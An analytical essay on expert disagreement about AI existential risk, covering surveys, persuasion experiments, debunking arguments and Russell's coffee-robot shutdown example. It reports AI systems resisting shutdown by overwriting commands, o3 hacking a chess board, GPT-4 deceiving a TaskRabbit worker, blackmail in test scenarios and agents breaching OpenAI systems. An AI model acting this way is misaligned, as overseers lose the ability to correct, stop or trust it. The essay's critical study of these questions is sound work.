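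Field drew the questions from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and turned the top nine into statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the statements, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives shortened versions of the statements and each group's average rating.

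| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
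| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI. Those with the tool view also wanted AGI sooner.

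These correlations don't show that experts fall into two camps. The same beliefs would go together if experts ranged evenly from unworried to very worried, just as height and weight are correlated even though people don't divide into two body types. Two of the five statements that define the views concern how seriously to take the risk, not what AI is like. Part of the pattern may therefore only be that people who think the risk is overstated don't think researchers should be concerned about it.

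Some participants probably held parts of both views. Anyone who thinks AIs will have no drives should reject the idea that self-preservation drives will emerge. If everyone had treated these two statements as exact opposites, each group's two averages would add up to 6. The averages for industry staff add up to 6.86, so several of them probably agreed with both statements.

### Drives and off switches

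The three groups gave similar ratings to the statement that self-preservation drives will emerge (3.71, 3.35 and 3.36). They disagreed far more about the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, which safety researchers rated 1.29, academics 2.93 and industry staff 2.71.

An AI researcher could expect advanced AI to develop a drive to keep running and still trust that people could switch it off. The experts may therefore disagree less about whether AI will be an agent than about how much control people would keep over one. They also disagree about timing. The safety researchers were much more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI and much less inclined to think it is too far away to worry about. People who expect AGI soon have less reason to assume that someone will have built a reliable off switch by then.

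The wording of the statements could explain some of this. A single exception makes "always" false, and looking for exceptions is part of a safety researcher's job. In the full statement about drives, they emerge "spontaneously". A safety researcher might think they would follow from whatever goal the AI was pursuing, and so rate the statement lower.

A larger problem is that there were probably only seven safety researchers. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7 and 3.71 is 26/7), which is very unlikely unless there were seven of them. The industry averages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 people. If seven safety researchers rated the off switch, their ratings add up to nine, so at least five of them strongly disagreed.

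The survey included only seven safety researchers and some 55 academics, so chance could shift any difference between the groups by about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction. They differ by about 1.2 standard deviations on the off switch, so that disagreement is probably real, at least for people who join safety fellowships. They differ by about 0.35 on self-preservation drives, which is compatible with either no difference or a large one, so the survey is poor evidence that the groups agree about drives.

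Some participants rejected the choice between tool and agent in their written answers. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that it comes from "rogue AI" and said the real danger is slow damage to society from things like fake news and inequality. Another was more worried about "evil corporations" than evil AI. Either participant could see AI as a tool and still be very worried.

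### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from that literature. Those who knew "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

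Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the correlation is −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. With a sample this small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to almost zero.

The abstract also makes the experts look less informed than they were. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so more than 37% must have heard of it.

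Experts can also understand the idea without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". About half of the participants agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, far more than knew the term well. A researcher who has noticed that a program can't collect rewards after it is switched off has understood much of the argument. Also, 41% of these experts knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, but few people would attribute their opinions about machine learning to that gap.

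The correlation could also run the other way. These terms come up mostly in writing about AI safety, and people who think the whole subject is silly have little reason to read it. The seven safety researchers could produce most of the correlation by themselves. Suppose that familiarity makes no difference within their group or among everyone else. The difference between the two groups would still create a correlation of roughly:

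r ≈ −p × (1 − p) × (gap in belief) × (gap in familiarity)

Here p is the share of safety researchers, about 0.08, and both gaps are in standard deviations. The gap in belief that risks are overstated is about 1.43. If the gap in familiarity is 1.5, which seems plausible for people on a safety fellowship, the result is −0.08 × 0.92 × 1.43 × 1.5, or about −0.16. That is more than two-thirds of the correlation Field found. People can learn the vocabulary well on a safety fellowship, but most of those who join are presumably worried already.

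### Short doses of argument

If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, sceptics should become more worried when they read the arguments. Field tested this by randomly assigning each participant one of four passages, which took less than five minutes to read. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

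Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation that the lack of movement in participants' answers is a sign of robust worldviews. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Using each person's earlier answers would probably lower that threshold only to around 0.5, and five minutes of reading would rarely change a professional's mind that much.

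Some critics have the opposite fear, that stories about extinction are too effective and draw attention away from present harms such as biased systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this using news headlines in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They found no such distraction, and participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

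Longer exposure to the arguments did change some minds in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

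The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) stayed in the same probability band. The table groups attendees by how much they said they had known about the arguments and omits the one person who had known nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
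| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, attendees who knew the arguments well and those who did not gave similar estimates. This seems to contradict Field's correlation, but everyone there had chosen to attend an evening event about human extinction, and people who were both uninformed and unworried had probably stayed at home.

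Newcomers' estimates rose most, as one would expect if unfamiliarity had kept them low. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people shaken by the talk might have underrated how much they had known beforehand. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. There was no comparison group, the two speakers ran the survey themselves, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The result is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates that evening, but it supports little beyond that.

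It also doesn't show that the people who barely changed their views were closed-minded, since they may already have known the material.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of its members.

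The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to new AI systems, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

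Unfamiliarity with the concerned group's arguments can't easily explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end of the project, the sceptics listed most of the group's main arguments, including instrumental convergence, which one sceptic called "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. But only one concerned participant seems to have listed that argument, so the omission is weak evidence that the sceptics had misunderstood.

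However, Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament, where participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Anyone the arguments had already persuaded would not have qualified. The project shows that well-informed sceptics exist, but it can't show how many other sceptics would change their minds if they knew more.

### What the sceptics doubted

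The two groups disagreed most about AI acting on its own. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for separate estimates of three ways AI could cause human extinction by 2100. The table gives the medians.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intends it | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Humans misuse AI | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

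Some of the sceptics' doubts, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, apply to all three causes. If those doubts account for the ratio of 17, something specific to AI acting with intent accounts for a further factor of about 36. The sceptics may doubt that AI will be an agent. They may also have a longer timeline in mind, because an AI that wipes out humanity without human help presumably has to be more capable than one that helps a terrorist.

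The sceptics gave some weight to the possibility that AI will remain tool-like and affect the world much as the internet has. But they also considered futures in which AI is an agent and turns out well, because it shares human values or because people or other AIs keep it under control. They generally accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but doubted that such goals were much more likely than harmless ones. The concerned group replied that an AI could cause extinction without wanting anyone dead, as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.

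One sceptic, under the alias Gus, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%. This is hardly the tool view, yet it is compatible with a very low overall estimate. If extinction by 2100 also requires three other things to happen, each with a one-in-five chance given the earlier ones, the total is:

0.15 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or 0.12%

The three steps are only an illustration, but they show how someone can take agency seriously and still arrive at the sceptics' median. Such a calculation is weak because the steps are not independent. An AI clever enough to hide its goals is probably also better at getting round safeguards, so the probabilities of the later steps should be higher than for an ordinary machine.

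A call between Blake, a sceptic, and Wesley, from the concerned group, came close to the root of the disagreement. Blake doubted that current safeguards were sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless futures nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well: "Why does the complexity save you?" They disagreed about what to expect when nobody can predict what will happen, which has little to do with whether AI is a tool or an agent.

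The estimates are also an incomplete measure of loss-of-control risk, because Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently governs a large and prosperous human population would not count. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Most sceptics expected it to happen eventually, though three of the 11 answered "never".

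### What would change a sceptic's mind

The sceptics expected evidence to change their estimates more than arguments had. Participants forecast whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would rise to 1%, about ten times their original estimate. They expected to change their estimates very little if AI solved new mathematical problems, which it has since done.

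Not every display of bad behaviour would have this effect. Another question asked whether developers would disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for instance by hacking on its own or evading limits on its activities. The agents in the OpenAI incident of 2026 did things of this kind, though the incident may not meet the question's exact terms. The median sceptic gave such an event a 5% chance by 2030 but expected it to raise the risk estimate only to 0.20%.

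These are people's predictions about their own future opinions, and they may be wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who thinks AI is harmless may expect any "yes" to rest on a technicality. After the OpenAI incident, critics did argue that the company's security had failed and that talk of rogue agents was misplaced.

The concerned group and the sceptics also differed over whose change of mind would affect their own estimates. If respected alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates at all. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters. Each group may be sensible to rely on judges it has reasons to trust, but the other group's experts could therefore take a long time to persuade it.

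### Correction, suppression or entrenchment?

If technical training corrects the impression that machines are agents, the people who build AI should be the most inclined to see it as a tool. The industry staff in Field's survey gave the tool statement its highest rating, but there were only 14 of them, and their difference from academics could easily be chance. They were also just as likely as academics to expect self-preservation drives. About half of all the experts expected such drives, so training evidently doesn't remove the idea from everyone. We can't tell from this survey whether training makes the idea less common, because Field did not ask anyone without it.

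This research cannot show whether experts still have the intuition but suppress it, because no participants had to answer quickly.

The safety researchers' answers are consistent with entrenchment, but they are equally consistent with those researchers never having had the intuition and simply finding the arguments convincing. The eight-week project provides better evidence about a simpler idea, that arguing with opponents hardens people's views. No concerned participant became more worried, and about as many sceptics raised their estimates as lowered them, so the gap between the two sides remained but did not widen. The project shows little about technical training, though, because most of the sceptics were general forecasters.

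Gus's comments are slight evidence that intuitions about minds can survive long exposure to the arguments. During the project, Gus wrote "I think extinction risk is an ASI sentience risk" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and doubted that current methods would produce sentience. The argument about shutdown doesn't depend on sentience. But Gus added that one might just call sentience "independent agency", and if Gus meant that, the disagreement with the concerned group was mostly about how soon AI would have independent agency.

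## Are these intuitions good evidence about the risk?

Some people who fear losing control of AI have worked through the argument about shutdown. Probably many more have only a feeling about what machines are like, which may come from a machine's voice, a film or an unreliable laptop. Psychologists can partly explain that feeling, and some critics treat the explanation as a reason to discount fears about AI. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

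### The debunking argument

Korman and Locke (2021) give the example of Nysha, who reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia. She then learns that the author has had no contact with Namibia, even second-hand, and made everything up. She should drop the belief, because the author could easily have written the same thing if Namibia had no butterflies.

The version for AI goes roughly like this:

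1. People fear that AI will escape human control because they see it as an agent with motives of its own.
2. They see agents so readily that they would see one in AI whether or not it had such motives.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
4. So the fear is no evidence that AI will escape human control.

In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) separates a debunking argument's claim about what explains a belief from its claim that this explanation undermines the belief, and an opponent of the argument can dispute either claim.

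The psychologist Iris Berent defends a claim of the first kind in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). People expect a ball to move only when something pushes it, but they expect a person to get up from the couch unprompted, because people have minds. Berent argues that we intuitively treat mind and matter as entirely separate, so we are disturbed by a robot vacuum cleaner, which is matter that seems to think. In her account, people credit the machine with an immaterial mind rather than accept that matter can think. This combination of mind and matter frightens them, and they take their fright as a sign that the machine is menacing. She notes that people told stories about rebellious clay golems long before there were computers.

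The golem stories are good evidence that people would imagine a rebellion even if AI were harmless, but weaker evidence that this tendency is why people fear AI now. In the Corion experiments, making a machine seem far more autonomous raised perceived harm only slightly, and in a Quinnipiac poll, more Americans said they were concerned about human misuse than about autonomous agents. Even if the public were fully convinced that AI lacks agency, most of their worry about AI might therefore remain.

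Step 2 is also too strong. Heider and Simmel's students saw triangles as people, so people clearly sometimes perceive agency where there is none. But the people Ladak and colleagues surveyed saw far less agency in a rock than in any AI system, so their perception does respond to differences between things. These intuitions are therefore still some evidence, even though they are sometimes wrong.

### Ambition and evolution

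The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun apply a similar argument to motives in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as often violent primates. They say AI never went through natural selection, so it did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They suggest the link might seem less obvious if we had evolved from elephants, since female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

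The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same case in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), comparing the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they can outfly eagles. He had been blunter in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

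They are right that intelligence doesn't imply ambition. But the lack of an evolutionary history is less reassuring now than it was in 2019, because developers train language models on what people have written. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that this text contains all sorts of human schemes for deceiving others and gaining power, and that a model could copy and generalise them. Developers try to suppress such behaviour with further training, perhaps only superficially. A guess based on how humans behave is therefore less foolish for a language model than for a chess program. (Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, are otherwise critical of research on AI scheming.)

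Pinker also observed that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems. This falls far short of taking over the lab, but it makes Pinker's observation much less reassuring.

### Debunking the reassuring intuitions

The same argument applies to the intuition that a machine is only a tool. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov told an interviewer that a machine would always remain a tool to help players prepare and would never beat him. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell this story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that people instinctively sort the world into living things and objects, because the difference mattered to our ancestors, and then expect anything they class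 as an object to behave mechanically. This evolutionary story is speculative, as is the one about primates. But if it is right, Kasparov would have felt the same confidence whether or not a computer was about to beat him.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject anthropomorphic arguments that favour their own side, such as the idea that AIs will want revenge for years of unpaid work. But expecting AIs to show human restraint is also anthropomorphic, and it can make people feel safer than they should. Someone who sees an AI run a company skilfully may assume that it would stop short of ruining people, as most human managers would, but being good at planning doesn't give an AI a conscience.

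Pinker's reply to a more careful version of the fear may contain a mistake of this kind. In that version, people give an AI a goal such as making paper clips, and it pursues the goal literally even though this harms everyone. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would understand what its makers meant. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would understand, but worry that it wouldn't care. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something counts against his reply, since understanding a request is also different from wanting to fulfil it.

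Arguments about evolved psychology are hard to limit to the beliefs one dislikes. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, makes a similar complaint about philosophers who use evolution to attack selected moral beliefs. Kahane concludes that if such arguments work at all, they force a radical revision of our values. People who dismiss the fear of AI because evolution shaped it should be equally suspicious of their feeling that a computer could never be a threat.

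### A robot that fetches coffee

The main theoretical argument for the risk starts with a claim the sceptics accept, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) defends this "orthogonality thesis" in *The superintelligent will*, and Pinker, Zador and LeCun say nearly the same when they separate intelligence from motivation. They disagree with Bostrom about his second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals lead to similar subgoals.

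LeCun posted the Terminator article online, and Stuart Russell replied in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's example, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, is a toy Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent collects rewards by choosing actions whose results depend partly on chance. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

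Let the reward be 1 and let p be the chance that the human would switch the robot off before it finishes. If the robot otherwise always succeeds, then:

expected reward if it leaves the button alone = 1 − p

expected reward if it presses the button = 1

Pressing is better whenever the chance p is above zero, however small. Russell stresses that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". "Desire" here means only that the robot picks the action with the highest expected reward.

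Russell called this a simple mathematical observation that nobody could answer. That is true of the toy model, but people can still dispute whether real systems resemble it. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty c for pressing the button. The expected reward for pressing becomes 1 − c, and the robot leaves the button alone if c is larger than p. With a 1% chance of shutdown, a penalty of 0.02 is enough. But the designers have to anticipate the button press, and a penalty on it would not cover other actions open to a more capable robot, such as locking the kitchen door or hiding the human's glasses.

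Pinker thinks that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly give it control of the world without testing it. He may be right, but testing is less reliable when a system learns its goal. The agent that learned to go to a particular spot, rather than to collect the coin there, would have passed every test in which the coin was in that spot.

The argument is also less clear-cut for agents with more complicated goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In Russell's toy example, an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected reward. But owning a shipping company might make an agent one millionth more likely to deliver a parcel on time, and it is less obvious that this gives the agent a reason to buy one. The argument is easier to make for a robot with a hand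 near its off switch than for one that supposedly wants to acquire the world's resources.

### What this means for people who fear sentient machines

The coffee calculation doesn't refer to feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Deep Blue had no passion for chess but still behaved as though it wanted to win. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Vinding's *Consciousness*, explicitly leaves open whether such a system would have experiences.

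Most of the US adults surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought that subjective experience would make AI systems more dangerous. Proof that an AI feels nothing would reassure someone who thinks this way, but it would not change how the AI behaves. A government that waited for signs of sentience before requiring a reliable off switch could act too late for the switch to work.

Sentience could still matter indirectly. If machines needed feelings to plan well, a machine without them would be less capable and so less dangerous. Deep Blue is evidence that planning well doesn't require feelings, though chess is a narrow test. Feelings might also give a machine motives beyond its existing goal, such as a dread of being turned off, or they might make it kinder.

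Many people who say they fear sentience in machines may actually fear autonomy. The Corion experiments suggest that people find a sentient machine threatening partly because they assume it is also autonomous. Their worry could be reasonable even though they attached it to the wrong trait. They would judge actual systems better by asking what goals those systems pursue and whether anyone can stop them.

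### When is it accurate to treat AI as an agent?

The coffee argument applies to a real system only if that system steers towards outcomes. One test is whether the intentional stance, which treats the system as having beliefs and desires, predicts its behaviour in new situations better than a simpler description does. "It wants the coin" predicted the coin agent's behaviour until the researchers moved the coin, while "it wants to reach the coin's original spot" still predicted it afterwards. So people can correctly judge that a machine has a goal but misidentify the goal.

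The stance becomes more useful as AI systems work for longer without help. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI systems can pursue autonomously doubles every seven months. At that rate, a limit of one hour becomes eight hours in 21 months. An agent on a long task will meet errors and dead ends that nobody planned for, and we can then predict more of its behavior by assuming it is trying to finish the job than from any list of instructions. For example, an agent asked to solve a coding problem may decide by itself to download a software library. No human directed the individual steps in the OpenAI incident of 2026 either.

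An AI that works unsupervised for a long time shows agency more than autonomy, because people usually still set the task. But the argument that an AI might resist shutdown assumes only that it has an unfinished task, no matter who set it.

Summerfield and colleagues nevertheless think that AI researchers have often treated models as agents on poor evidence. They compare research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers were thrilled. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, repeatedly asked for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had unknowingly cued many of Nim's signs.

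They see similar habits in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Other experiments use a fictional office in which blackmail is almost the only way to reach the goal the researchers have set. If a model blackmails someone in this setting, the experiment shows that it can do so, but not how often it would in an ordinary office.

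In one experiment, researchers told models to work through a set of maths problems and then, partway through, told them to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that conflicting instructions can explain such results. They propose testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, such as one where a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If models respond just as inconsistently in the dessert story, the shutdown results can be explained without supposing that the models want to stay on.

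This experiment would be useful and probably cheap. Whatever the result, a system that ignores a stop command because it is confused has still failed to stop. The explanation matters mostly for predicting later behavior, because a confused system should improve with clearer instructions, while one that protects an unfinished task may look for a less noticeable way to protect it.

The same critique contains some evidence for treating models as agents. When researchers set OpenAI's model o3 to play chess against a much stronger program, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues agree that this can fairly be called "hacking", but object that the researchers also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks. Someone who assumed that the model wanted to win and didn't much care how would have predicted the rewriting quite well.

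Their deeper objection is that a language model has no single identity. It resembles an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. But the same comparison can support the opposite conclusion. While a role lasts, the character's goals are a good guide to what the model will do, and most users meet the same character, the helpful assistant that the developers trained it to play. Actions taken in character can also have real effects. The OpenAI agents got into real systems, so the complaint about fictional offices does not apply to them, but the complaint about missing comparisons does, because a single incident is little evidence of how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

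### Mental language in AI research

Researchers use mental language about AI more and more. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this in 158,847 abstracts of computer science papers. They hid words such as "model" from RoBERTa, an older language program, and had it calculate which pronouns would best fill the gap:

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

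In papers on large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one anthropomorphic sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if its score is above zero. This is a low bar, because one sentence is enough and some high-scoring verbs are common in writing about these models. The figures also measure wording, so they don't show how many of these researchers believe their models have minds.

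Ibrahim and Cheng accept that such language is often useful, but worry that it narrows the search for solutions. A researcher who thinks of a model as a liar may try to make it honest, while one who thinks of it as playing a role may look for the role in the training data. Both approaches could be worth trying. Strategic deception also seems hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes and wants the victim to believe.

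Some critics go further and treat behaviour as no evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the machine could have it, such as a link between its words and the things they refer to. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that this rule leads to absurd conclusions. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that half of all AI systems have the required feature, that only those systems can have the ability, and that 40% of them do, which makes 20% overall. Among systems with the feature, passing a test raises the chance of the ability to 80%. If a pass on its own must leave the overall chance at 20%, then the chance that a system has the feature, given that it passed, has to be:

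0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Before the test, the probability that a machine has what it needs for the ability was 50%. So under this rule, passing lowers that probability and failing raises it.

A weaker rule, that behaviour is only slight evidence, seems more sensible. Rushing objects that it either repeats the error or implies that sophisticated behaviour is very common. That implication has some plausibility, at least for text, because language models have made fluent writing extremely common. So the weaker rule may be about right for what a chatbot says about itself, but too strict for an agent that gains access to a server.

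Scientists have also made the opposite mistake of underrating minds. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, a fear of anthropomorphism led them to do this with animals for much of the twentieth century, and they have since found complex thinking in crows, octopuses and honey bees. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a machine performed well but dismiss the performance as imitation. Whether the machine is imitating often makes little practical difference to loss-of-control risk, because a system that only imitates a determined intruder can still get past the same security measures.

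### Losing control without a rebel

People who intuitively look for agents can also miss a danger that involves no rebellious machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do more of the work.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. Laws and votes are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so making too many of them miserable is risky. Culture also depends on people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need human cooperation less, and people lose much of their bargaining power.

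Each step can look sensible, and every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked. A bank that lets AI assess its loans saves money, and its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Loss of control in one area can then spread to another, for instance if companies that hardly employ anyone use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

No single event in this story looks like an escape, and there is no villain. The bank can switch its AI off at any time, but this obvious safeguard works badly because the bank won't use it if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan. When Wuttke and colleagues described a government in this position, most participants felt a loss of control, so people can see the danger once someone describes it. But the dependence is much harder to notice than a robot that disobeys an order.

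The argument has weak points. People would still own the companies and elect the governments, and earlier waves of automation made many workers richer without ending democracy. Governments funded mainly by oil are a rough precedent for rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes, and many of them treat their citizens badly. Norway doesn't, probably in part because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Whether people keep control may therefore depend on how strong their institutions are before they rely on AI.

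### Why debunking the fear does not make the risk low

Suppose someone would put the chance of losing control at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, without consulting their intuitions. They then notice that AI frightens them. The rule for updating on this is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the fear if the risk is real / chance of the fear if it is not)

If the fear is three times as likely when the risk is real as when it isn't, the estimate rises from 5% to about 14% (odds of 3 to 19). If a debunking argument shows that the fear is equally likely either way, the estimate returns to 5%. It would fall below 5% only if the fear were more likely when the risk isn't real, which nobody has argued. Similarly, learning that the author made up the book on Namibia doesn't show that the country has no monarch butterflies.

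Other evidence is also still good even if these intuitions are unreliable. Korman imagines a teacher who finds that all 30 students on next term's class list are named Sam. That would be an enormous coincidence, but the list is still good evidence that they all have that name. Similarly, anyone can check the arithmetic of the coffee robot, whatever they feel about robots. Personal estimates of the risk are easier to bias. Summerfield and colleagues warn that much of the research on scheming comes from a close-knit community whose members already worry about AI, which could affect how they read an ambiguous transcript or whether they put the risk at 5% or 25%.

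Berent concedes that the psychology of fear does not prove a robot rebellion impossible. She thought one was far off because of what AI could do in 2020, when Siri answered a request for restaurants that were not McDonald's by listing McDonald's. Pinker gave a similar example, a program that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac". These were reasonable points about the AI of the time, but they are now badly out of date. Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who observed that an AI trying to improve itself would need chip factories, enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world. That is a better reason to expect that any takeover would be slower and more visible, and it doesn't depend on why people are afraid.
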